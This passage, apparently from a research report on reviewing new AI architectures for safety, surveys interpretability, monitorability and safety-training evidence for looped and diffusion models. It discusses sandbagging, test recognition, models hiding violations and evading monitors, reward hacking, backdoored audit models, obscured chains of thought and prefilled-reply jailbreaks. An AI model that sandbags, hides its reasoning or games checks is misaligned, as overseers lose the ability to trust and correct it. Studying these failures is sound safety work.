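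These examples establish that such behaviour happens. How often it happens, and whether it matters in harder tasks, remains unknown.

### The monitorability comparison

Engels and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could tell what had influenced the model by reading its finished reasoning and answer. They used a public suite of twelve tests, but only six allowed a comparison. In five of the excluded tests, at least one model did not respond enough to the change the test introduced. In the other, which checked for deception about a failed task, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. They judged the two models "similarly monitorable" on the six usable tests, but had not decided in advance how large a difference would count as dissimilar.

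DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning than Gemma on every test, and shorter reasoning is generally harder to monitor, so the result may understate how monitorable the design is. But its answers ran over many canvases, which it writes in order like an ordinary model, so any loss of monitorability within a single canvas could have gone unnoticed. Future models with larger canvases could do more of their reasoning inside one.

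The monitor also saw only finished text, so the experiment does not show whether reading the vectors between steps would help catch a problem. There is fairly strong evidence that one tool gives correct readings at one point in DiffusionGemma's computation, but no direct evidence that those readings are useful for oversight. Using them would also take a lot of computation, because a monitor would have to process the likely tokens from every step.

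These results depend partly on the formula for s, which pulls each vector towards the embeddings of real tokens, and heavy reinforcement learning could undo them. Engels and colleagues also say the transparency they found may belong to an early stage in the training of text diffusion models, and they want developers to repeat the audit on each new latent reasoning model. An admission based on this study should therefore cover DiffusionGemma's design and style of training, not text diffusion in general.

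### What carried over to other designs

Researchers developed most interpretability tools on transformers that write from left to right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that attempts to adapt these tools to other designs have had varying success.

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) was an early test of interpretability tools on Mamba and RWKV, recurrent models that update a fixed-size memory instead of looking back over all earlier tokens as a transformer does. One of the tools was steering, which adds a vector during the computation to make a behaviour more or less likely. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in a similar transformer, and in both models it had almost no effect on some behaviours, such as flattering agreement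 with the user.

The tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that learns a small correction for each layer, worked on both recurrent designs after refitting. Its predictions improved with depth, as they do in transformers, but in Mamba's earliest layers it returned the input tokens. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba using the same table of vectors for input and output. A review could easily overlook that choice, which is separate from recurrence, but it changed the tool's output.

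They did not try circuit analysis, which traces how particular parts of a model produce a behaviour. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) applied it to Mamba, using a task in which the model must work out who receives something in a sentence. Engels and colleagues report that activation patching can identify this circuit. This method copies a vector from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes.

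Patching is harder to interpret in mixture-of-experts models. Barez and colleagues explain that a patched vector can change which experts, or sub-networks, the later layers select. If the output then changes, the cause may be the information in the patch or the switch of experts. Some models have 256 or more experts in a layer, so a circuit search also has far more paths to cover. Many current language models use this design, so the difficulty may already affect a reference architecture.

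There is some reason to expect tools to carry over from one loop of a looped transformer to the next. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that the repeated layers tend to go through the same stages of processing as an ordinary model, and to repeat them on every loop. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this with probes, small classifiers that learn to predict something from a model's internal vectors. On an Ouro model, probes trained to rank answers by quality on the second or third loop worked on the fourth without measurable loss. They also worked without retraining on sibling versions of the model, but those share its design, so this is little evidence about whether probes transfer to a different one.

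Even "looped" is too broad a category for a permitted set. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models such as Ouro, which carry the prompt forward only in the looped state, from models such as Huginn, which receive the prompt again on every loop. A tool that works on Ouro may not work on Huginn.

Text diffusion models have required new sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks each of a model's internal vectors into a large set of features, only a few of them active at once, which people then try to label. The models in *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) start from masked text and gradually fill it in. Their internal vectors vary with how much text is still masked, so the autoencoders had to learn from examples at all levels of masking. *DLM-Scope* (2026) also trained new autoencoders,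 trying separate versions for masked and unmasked text.

Across these studies, tools trained on the new model have generally done better than the plain logit lens, which depends on the model's layout suiting it. But the developer has to validate a refitted tool again, because its record on the old design doesn't show that it is correct on the new one.

### When a readable pattern does no work

Interpretability tools are hard to validate because a tool can find a clear pattern that plays no part in the model's behaviour. Researchers have repeatedly run into this problem with latent reasoning models. Two of the most studied of these models, Coconut and CODI, learn to replace written reasoning with a short series of vectors.

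Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues got encouraging results from a one-billion-parameter CODI model in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* In a typical problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 more members, and then everyone on the team recruits 2 more people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. Using the logit lens, the researchers found the 8 in the third latent vector and the 16 in the fifth.

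They then replaced these vectors with averages from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same when the other problems had the same intermediate number. When the number was different, accuracy fell, and the model sometimes gave the answer that the substituted number implied. The intervention results matched the lens readings, which is much stronger evidence than a readable number alone.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tried the logit lens method on a larger scale. When the models answered arithmetic problems correctly, the researchers could recover the expected reasoning in up to 65 to 93 per cent of cases. They recovered it less often when the answer was wrong. A second method, which did not require knowing the expected reasoning in advance, found a verified explanation for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

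This result is awkward for oversight because people most need to read a model's reasoning when it departs from what they expect. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that failure to find an explanation could be treated as a warning sign. That might help, though an overseer would know only that something was unusual, not what.

Earlier researchers found that on puzzles that require following links through a network, Coconut's latent vectors seemed to hold several possible paths at once and then narrow them down, much like a search. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a control model that had similar training but passed no vectors back into itself. Removing Coconut's latent vectors altogether lowered its accuracy on these puzzles only from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent. The vectors did matter for arithmetic, where removing them cut accuracy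 from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent.

A reviewer who saw only the search-like pattern might have concluded that people could follow Coconut's reasoning. Aswal and colleagues argue that such claims need a matched control and a causal test, and an admission procedure could reasonably require both. Even with both, the evidence here comes from small models that learned from written solutions. Cywinski and colleagues warn that a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no written reasoning to imitate, might develop representations far harder to read.

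### Planting the same flaw in both designs

A causal test can show that a tool's reading of a model is correct, but testing whether the tools catch problems requires models with known problems. The developer could train the same hidden flaw into a model of each design, give both models to auditors who do not know what the flaw is, and compare how often they find it in each.

Paulo and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind. They took a Mamba model and a transformer of similar size with the same pre-training data, and made eleven versions of each, one per task. Each version was trained to give wrong answers when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and right answers when it contained "Alice". The team then trained probes to predict the truth from the models' internal vectors on easy "Alice" questions, and tested them on hard "Bob" questions. They also built detectors that used the probes'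 outputs across the layers to flag "Bob" questions as abnormal.

The table gives average results for three ways of building these tools. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Probe, Mamba | Probe, transformer | Detector, Mamba | Detector, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
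| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The probes did somewhat better on Mamba than on the transformer and the detectors somewhat worse, so a reviewer would need a separate result for each tool. The averages also don't show that the probes performed close to chance on both designs in two of the eleven tasks. The probes would still have passed on those tasks if the test required only that they do as well on Mamba as on the transformer.

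Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic audit in *AuditBench*, though their main results cover a single architecture. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary transformer, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two ways of instilling each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

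With conversation alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool had a second model write many varied texts for the target to continue, and raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the target. Tools that read or alter internal states raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

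Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they made a large difference on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, raising the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. On another model, which cheated at impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected results, they correctly picked out features related to programming contests. The agent still failed to find the cheating because it kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

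An audit should measure how much each tool adds, because a tool that adds nothing on the reference architecture can easily do "no worse than before" on the new one. Suppose auditors find the flaw in 40 per cent of the reference models without a tool and in 60 per cent with it. On the new design, they find it in 40 per cent without the tool and 45 per cent with it. The tool still runs and helps a little, but its benefit has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 5. If the figures for the new design were instead 20 and 40 per cent, the tool would have kept its full benefit but the design would be harder to audit, which a reviewer would also want to know.

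The two models must also be closely matched. In *AuditBench*, average success across the tools ranged from 51.3 to 22.2 per cent depending only on how the team had trained the behaviour and its concealment, so a difference in training could easily outweigh the effect of the architecture. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often each behaviour appeared and how often each model confessed, and a comparison between designs would need the same checks on both models. It would also need enough runs to separate a real difference from chance. AI investigators make repeated runs practical, whereas human auditors cannot repeat a test once they know the answer.

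The only model built on a new architecture may be too weak to test. Wang and colleagues tried a monitorability test on Huginn, but the model made little use of the planted hints and did not reliably follow instructions, so they based their main results on other models. A developer with such a model would have to train a better one to produce the evidence needed for admission, which is one reason to allow limited building before a final decision.

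Planted flaws may not resemble real ones. Redwood Research recommends auditing games for checking whether an architecture makes misbehaviour harder to explain. It says the test model should be at least as hard to audit as current production models, and should misbehave in the ways that plausible training failures would cause. It also says auditors should work out what the model does wrong, what motivates it, when it happens and what training produced it. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be too easy to audit, because narrow training like theirs tends to change a small and readable part of a model's internal states.

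The most informative flaw to plant in an unfamiliar design would use whatever is new about that design. Engels and colleagues suggest training DiffusionGemma to reason strategically during its denoising steps and hide that reasoning from the final answer. One group of auditors could work from the finished text alone and another from the text and the intermediate drafts. This would directly test whether auditors can find something in the drafts that they would miss in the output. No such audit appears to have been published.

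## Whether evaluations and monitoring still measure what they should

A test has evaluation validity if its score still reflects the property its makers wanted to measure. A new architecture can destroy that validity without changing the score, because the score is informative about safety only if developers' assumptions about the model are correct. Testing and monitoring still look less dependent on architecture than interpretability tools do, since developers can give a looped transformer the same questions as an ordinary one and grade its answers the same way.

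### Getting a new design to show what it can do

Developers test models for dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards they need. The results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model to show its full ability. They can use better prompts, extra training, software tools or more time to think. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's scores as a lower bound on its abilities, because other prompts or tools might reveal more of them.

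Testers have years of practice with transformers that generate text from left to right. With a new design, they may not know which settings matter. A looped model tested with four loops might do better with eight, and a diffusion model might need more denoising steps than its default. If the testers missed this, they would record too low a score and the developer would apply safeguards that are too weak.

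Safety training can also lower a model's score without lowering its ability. One of OpenAI's tests covers the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. GPT-6 Astra got 63 per cent of the questions right, below the experts' 80 per cent. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, its score rose to 90 per cent. This correction works only if testers can tell a refusal from a failure, which may be harder when a new architecture fails in unfamiliar ways.

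A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to sandbag and concluded that if the model tried it covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Because the model was following instructions, the experiment tested its ability to sandbag, not its inclination to. But *Astra is hard to monitor*, a forum commentary on the model's system card, quotes an OpenAI researcher who had the impression that the model does sometimes sandbag.

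The commentary suggests looking for consistency across many tests, because failing a task well within its usual ability is a sign that a model is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. Testers need to know what a normal pattern of results looks like to use this check, and a new architecture can have an odd pattern for innocent reasons. Le and colleagues' looped model, for example, was better at mathematics but worse at predicting text. Testers would need results from several honest models of the new design before they could conclude much from an odd result. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an auditing game that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. An admission procedure could require a similar exercise on each new design.

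### When the model recognises the test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, spent three days evaluating GPT-6 Astra and reported its results in the system card. The model wrote that it was under evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high effort setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6 per cent at the maximum setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

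OpenAI tried to make a test harder to recognise by replaying 54,218 real coding tasks from its own employees. It kept each conversation up to a certain point and let its new model, GPT-6 Astra, continue from there. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model.

All these figures come from reading the chain of thought. If a new design let a model recognise tests just as often but mention it half as often, the measured rate of recognition would halve. The model's good behaviour would then look more trustworthy, although the behaviour had not changed. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning about oversight may not stay legible in the chain of thought.

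Counts of misbehaviour have the same weakness. In the replayed tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, which OpenAI presents as evidence that the newer model is better aligned. But OpenAI found the misbehaviour by judging the models' chains of thought, and it reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought reveals less. Some of the difference may therefore come from misbehaviour that OpenAI failed to detect. *Astra is hard to monitor* makes this objection to several of the card's results.

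The objection is weaker against tests that grade only what the model did. In one such test, OpenAI gave models security tasks that were extremely hard or impossible and left an off-limits service within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the service in 55.4 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Recognising the test could still have influenced GPT-6 Astra's result, because it often reasoned about whether the task was impossible by design.

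### OpenAI's monitorability tests

Monitorability is how well an overseer can identify what a model is doing from its reasoning, actions or internal states. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) measures it as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's actions. The result depends on both the model and the monitor. For example, a model that reasons honestly in French is unmonitorable to a monitor that can't read French. A comparison of two designs therefore has to use the same monitor for both, and a poor result might mean only that the monitor has to learn a new style of reasoning.

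Testers can only score a monitor if they know what the model did and why. Guan and colleagues built three types of test that provide this information in different ways.

An intervention test changes one thing in the prompt and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, testers might add a hint that the answer is D. If the model then picks D far more often, the hint must have influenced it, and the monitor should detect signs of that influence.

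A process test uses problems that people know how to solve in only a few ways. One problem is to find the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, given how far it travels and how long it normally lasts. Experts listed three methods, all from special relativity. If the model gets the right answer, it almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor should be able to identify which one.

An outcome-property test checks whether a monitor detects something testers can establish from the result. For example, if a model makes the checks pass on an impossible coding task, it must have cheated, and the monitor should find evidence of it.

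Each test gives the monitor only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or everything. Results from the actions and final answer alone are especially useful for deciding whether to admit an architecture, because they indicate how much oversight would remain if it produced no readable reasoning.

The basic score is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR,

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of bad runs and clears 80 per cent of good ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

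G-mean² suits comparisons between designs because it does not depend on how often each model misbehaves. F1, a more common measure, does depend on this because it combines the share of bad runs caught with the share of alarms that are correct. For example, if a monitor's TPR and TNR are both 0.99 and half of 10,000 runs are bad, its F1 is 0.99. If only 100 are bad, it raises 99 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and its F1 falls to 0.66. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases.

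Intervention tests need an adjustment, because a model might have picked the hinted answer anyway. Let P<sub>1</sub> be how often the model picks it with the hint and P<sub>0</sub> how often without. The smallest share of hinted answers that the hint must have caused is

R = (P<sub>1</sub> − P<sub>0</sub>) / P<sub>1</sub>,

and a monitor gets full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least that share. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model guesses among four options, so P<sub>0</sub> is 0.25. Given a hint, it follows the hint 80 per cent of the time and guesses otherwise, so P<sub>1</sub> is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85 and R is about 0.71. The hint really caused about 94 per cent of those answers. A monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get full marks.

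In examples like this, the share a monitor can safely miss equals P<sub>0</sub>. The test is therefore easier to pass for a design that often gives the hinted answer by chance. Guan and colleagues recommend tasks with a low baseline rate, and a reviewer comparing two architectures should also ask for that rate on each.

These tests work only if the model shows the behavior they look for, so better-behaved models are harder to measure. The comparison between DiffusionGemma and Gemma lost half its tests for this reason, and OpenAI leaves out GPT-6 Astra results that have fewer than three positive cases on an outcome-property test.

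In the original study, the researchers also deliberately trained some models to obscure their reasoning and confirmed that the tests detected it. An admission procedure should repeat this check on the new design, because a test that misses deliberate obscuring gives little reassurance about a normal model.

Outsiders can now run much of the monitorability evaluation themselves, because *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released the code for the score and most of the datasets. They would still need access to the model's raw reasoning, and developers would have to keep the public questions out of training data.

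### Two early warnings

A good monitorability score may reflect only a model's habit of thinking out loud. Two further measures address what the model could do instead.

Chain-of-thought controllability is a model's ability to control what its reasoning looks like. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, measures it by adding instructions about the reasoning to ordinary benchmark questions, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The score is the share of attempts in which the model complies. Low scores are reassuring because a model that cannot follow such instructions probably cannot disguise its reasoning either.

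The 13 models OpenAI tested scored between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. One open model's score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. OpenAI presented the test as an early warning, because following a formatting instruction is only a proxy for hiding a plan.

A developer can miss this warning if the test doesn't exist yet. Cheng (*Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any current model, but nobody noticed because the benchmark did not exist when the model came out.

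The other measure is the model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning, which Redwood proposed as a trigger for review. AISI reports this ability as a time horizon, which is how long people take on problems that the model solves half the time. As this horizon grows, the model can do more work that a chain-of-thought monitor cannot detect. This is also the measure that looping should affect most directly.

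### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

On 1 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth, another name for looping. A person with knowledge of the model's development told the site that the technique made the model better but also made it reveal less of its thinking. The Information added that this was not necessarily a significant problem in GPT-6 Astra, but could become one if developers took the technique further.

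Many outsiders assumed the worst. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) wrote that OpenAI was about to cross a safety red line. *Astra is hard to monitor*, which collects many of the reactions, reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Greenblatt thought the amount of looping seemed limited, but he mainly feared that OpenAI would increase it until the model did almost all its reasoning in vectors.

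About four hours after the story appeared, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's current models, including GPT-6 Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He said he wanted to prevent a race towards unmonitorable models "kicked off by confused reporting". His reply relieved some critics, including Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true but now thought the increase in depth was minor.

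OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and reported in the system card that chain-of-thought monitorability had fallen substantially. Averaged across the tests, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most reasoning lengths. This was mainly because the new model wrote shorter, sometimes empty, chains of thought and left out evidence the monitor needed.

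OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length and found that much of the gap closed as the chains grew longer. The gap remained on two tests, one involving destructive actions and the other measuring whether a patient's opinion had swayed a medical answer. In these cases, GPT-6 Astra gave reasons that looked independent of the influence the test had introduced.

When OpenAI instead compared the models at the same medium effort setting, GPT-6 Astra did worse on almost every test, because it writes much less at that setting. This comparison is more relevant to an admission decision, since people choose an effort setting, not a number of tokens. Matching the models by length is more useful for finding out why monitorability fell.

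The change in controllability was larger still. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction about its reasoning 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. AISI saw the same pattern in its own test, where GPT-6 Astra complied in 93 per cent of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48 per cent. AISI also estimated GPT-6 Astra's time horizon without written reasoning at 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It cautioned that the estimate for GPT-6 Astra might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

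In OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors with access to the model's actions caught far more sabotage than monitors limited to the chain of thought, and a highly sensitive monitor with the full record missed almost nothing. In the general suite, an action-only monitor scored higher on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, but a monitor with the full record scored lower on Astra at most lengths.

Only some of the improvement in action-only scores was real, so a reviewer should read the transcripts behind a score. GPT-6 Astra's final answers did mention more often what had influenced them. But on one sabotage test, Astra scored better only because it hid its violation less skilfully than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On a coding test, the difference came from false alarms about Sol.

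When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to avoid detection, the model sometimes succeeded, even against parts of OpenAI's monitoring system. But OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide long reasoning in unrelated text.

AISI could not complete its agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to complete tasks with many steps. It was therefore less sure how GPT-6 Astra's new abilities would affect monitoring in practice, and it made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. It also found that the model's reasoning was more compressed than its predecessors' and contained more phrases whose meaning was unclear. On long simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80 per cent of the reasoning summaries that OpenAI supplies to outside users were missing. OpenAI released the model before an independent tester had finished the tests most relevant to its use as an agent. Anyone designing an admission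 procedure would have to decide whether an unfinished test is a reason to wait.

OpenAI justified the release partly by citing tests in which GPT-6 Astra followed restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also extended its monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools. The company said it would not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that models were aligned, but did not specify the limit.

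Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 position paper that asked developers to report on monitorability. The system card reported on it in detail. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

### Why monitorability fell

Tomek Korbak, lead author of the position paper and then a researcher at OpenAI, attributed the fall to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture or to training that directly rewarded certain kinds of reasoning. OpenAI gave some evidence for this view in the system card. Controllability had risen during reinforcement learning, and across several generations of models it rose together with their ability to perform tasks without written reasoning. OpenAI was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not explain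 the difference in controllability.

That statement doesn't rule out an effect of architecture. It concerns controllability, while looping would probably first affect what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. If the two are linked, looping could affect controllability indirectly. The correlation OpenAI found is consistent with such a link, but both may also rise simply because the models are better overall.

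Greenblatt initially thought looping would leave the model dependent on written reasoning, though less so than before. Redwood later estimated that GPT-6 Astra might be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's other recent models, which gives this view some support. *Astra is hard to monitor* adds an argument from the trend, estimating that general progress would have brought the time horizon without written reasoning to between five and nine minutes, well short of 31 minutes. The estimate is informal and the 31-minute figure may be inflated, but the gap is large.

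The commentary also notes that controllability increased with GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI had found in March that reinforcement learning reduced it. The reversal is unexplained. Looping may be responsible, or the training data, which may now include many descriptions of how AI companies monitor chains of thought. Pachocki's own list included training in more complex environments, where reasoning is mixed with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems.

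In November, OpenAI published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It examined controllability and models' ability without written reasoning as proxies for monitorability. Lower perplexity and some architectural changes increased this ability, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase controllability. OpenAI called both proxies imperfect but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent.

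Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability p<sub>i</sub> to each token that actually comes next in a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>).

A model that gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on them, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. The goal of pre-training is to make this number as low as possible.

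As a model gets better at predicting text, it probably also gets better at reasoning silently, because human writing leaves out many steps. A textbook may print "17 × 24 = 408" with no working. To predict "408" with confidence, a model has to do the multiplication, or something equivalent, before it writes the token.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiles evidence that models with lower perplexity can consistently do more without writing, and argues that architectural improvements such as looping can add to the effect. The post asks every leading developer to publish how the two quantities relate in its own models, as OpenAI has done.

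These findings make the original disagreement less clear-cut, because developers adopt new architectures largely to improve their models. If looping lowers perplexity, and lower perplexity increases unwritten reasoning, then part of looping's effect on unwritten reasoning will look like an effect of greater intelligence. OpenAI and its critics could agree on every measurement and still disagree about how much of the unwritten reasoning to attribute to the architecture.

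### What a matched comparison would hold fixed

To separate the causes, a developer would have to train models that are as alike as possible except in architecture. The figures in this example are invented.

| Model | Relative training compute | Perplexity | Time horizon without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1 | 8.0 | 4 minutes |
| Looped transformer | 1 | 7.5 | 10 minutes |
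| Ordinary transformer, trained for longer | 1.5 | 7.5 | 6 minutes |

Looping raises the horizon from 4 minutes to 10 when compute is held fixed, but only from 6 to 10 when perplexity is held fixed. An ordinary transformer would also have gained the 2 minutes between those starting points by becoming a better predictor. A developer could make looping look more or less harmful by reporting only one comparison, so a reviewer should ask for both.

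The pre-training data would have to be the same, including any text about monitoring and any text written by other models. The amount and type of reinforcement learning would also have to match. This is difficult because two designs may learn at different speeds, so equal training can leave one much more capable than the other.

The developer would also have to control what the graders see during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, the language models grading their work could read their chain of thought. Anthropic had made the same mistake. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, and OpenAI was fairly confident that this kind of grading had put no significant direct pressure on GPT-6 Astra.

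Training that acts on a model's visible thoughts can greatly change what they reveal. Cheng quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run of this kind. Among the cases where the model exploited a flaw in the scoring, the share in which it gave no written sign of doing so rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run where the thoughts were not visible, the model's references to such exploits stayed roughly constant. Training alone can therefore produce the kind of change that an observer might attribute to architecture.

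Training can obscure a model's reasoning even when graders see only its outputs. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. Second, because later tokens depend on earlier ones, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe answer more likely, so training reinforces that reasoning. The second effect depends on the order in which a model writes, so it might work differently in a text diffusion model. The same training might therefore put different pressure on the reasoning of two architectures.

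Finally, the testers would have to use the same monitor, put equal work into elicitation, and report results by effort setting and by length of reasoning. They would also need several training runs of each design, because two models with the same architecture can differ by chance. This would be extremely expensive for a model as large as GPT-6 Astra. Developers could use smaller models, but would then have to assume that the effect of looping does not change with size.

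### What a gate on architecture alone would miss

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. If greater intelligence caused most of the fall in monitorability, restricting companies to a permitted set of architectures would not have prevented it. A company could keep the design of GPT-5.6 Sol, train it to a lower perplexity and lose much of the same monitorability without triggering a review. If architecture caused a large part of the fall, the restriction would have helped, provided that the change in architecture triggered a review.

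A trigger based only on opaque serial depth might not have led to a review of GPT-6 Astra. If the rule required review at twice the depth of a reference architecture, GPT-4, the model would have passed without review on Pachocki's figure. A trigger based on ability without written reasoning would have detected the jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes, whatever its cause. This is a good reason to run the tests on every new capable model, including those built on an already permitted design.

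The general trend also creates a problem for comparisons with a reference architecture. Suppose the best ordinary transformer scores 0.80 on a monitorability test one year, 0.70 the next and 0.60 the year after. A new design that matched the current transformer each year would always count as no worse, even though the score had fallen by a quarter. Reviewers could avoid this by also setting a fixed minimum score. An ordinary transformer might then fail too, which would force a decision about whether to keep building more capable models on the permitted design.

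A design that fails a test need not be ruled out for good. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output, without using a monitor or labelled examples. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor through compression, training against a monitor, or training on synthetic documents, and monitorability improved in all three. A developer could use such a method to repair a model and submit it again. The reviewer should then include some tests that the developer has not trained for, since the repair might improve the score more than it improves oversight.

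## Whether safety training holds on the new design

Safety training aims to prevent the bad behaviour that interpretability and monitoring help people catch. A developer typically trains a pre-trained model on examples of good replies, then rewards it for better replies over worse ones. Both stages adjust the model's weights, but a new architecture uses its weights in a different computation, so the same examples and rewards may produce different behaviour.

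### What safety training changes

To refuse a dangerous request, a model has to represent the request as dangerous and then turn that representation into a refusal. Pre-training seems to supply much of the first step. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, trained probes on five base Mamba models, and the probes distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with scores of 0.89 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. Safety training probably contributes more to the second step. In ordinary transformers, refusal depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal vectors. Adding this direction to the vectors makes refusal more likely, and removing it makes refusal less likely.

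A change of architecture could therefore leave the first step intact and break the second.

### When the first words do not come first

Qi, Panda and colleagues showed in 2024 that the safety of ordinary language models depends heavily on the first few tokens of the reply, a weakness called shallow alignment. Training that mainly shapes the opening may protect a text diffusion model less, because it can write the middle of a reply before the opening.

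In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this on LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion models that start from a blank reply and fill it in over many steps. They compared each model's safety-trained version with its base version. Before generation began, they fixed a short phrase of agreement or refusal at a chosen place in the reply to a harmful request, then let the model fill in the rest.

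Safety-trained LLaDA normally gave unsafe answers to 1.3 per cent of the requests. That rose to 93.9 per cent with a phrase of agreement at the start of the reply, and to 29.7 per cent with the phrase three-quarters of the way through. Dream's rate rose from 1.9 per cent to 74.1 per cent with the phrase at the start and 5.1 per cent with it late. A phrase of refusal had the opposite effect on the base models. It cut base LLaDA's unsafe answers from 86.3 per cent to 7.7 per cent when placed at the start and to 41.9 per cent when placed late. The opening of the reply still matters most, but words far from it can also determine whether the answer is unsafe if the model settles them early.

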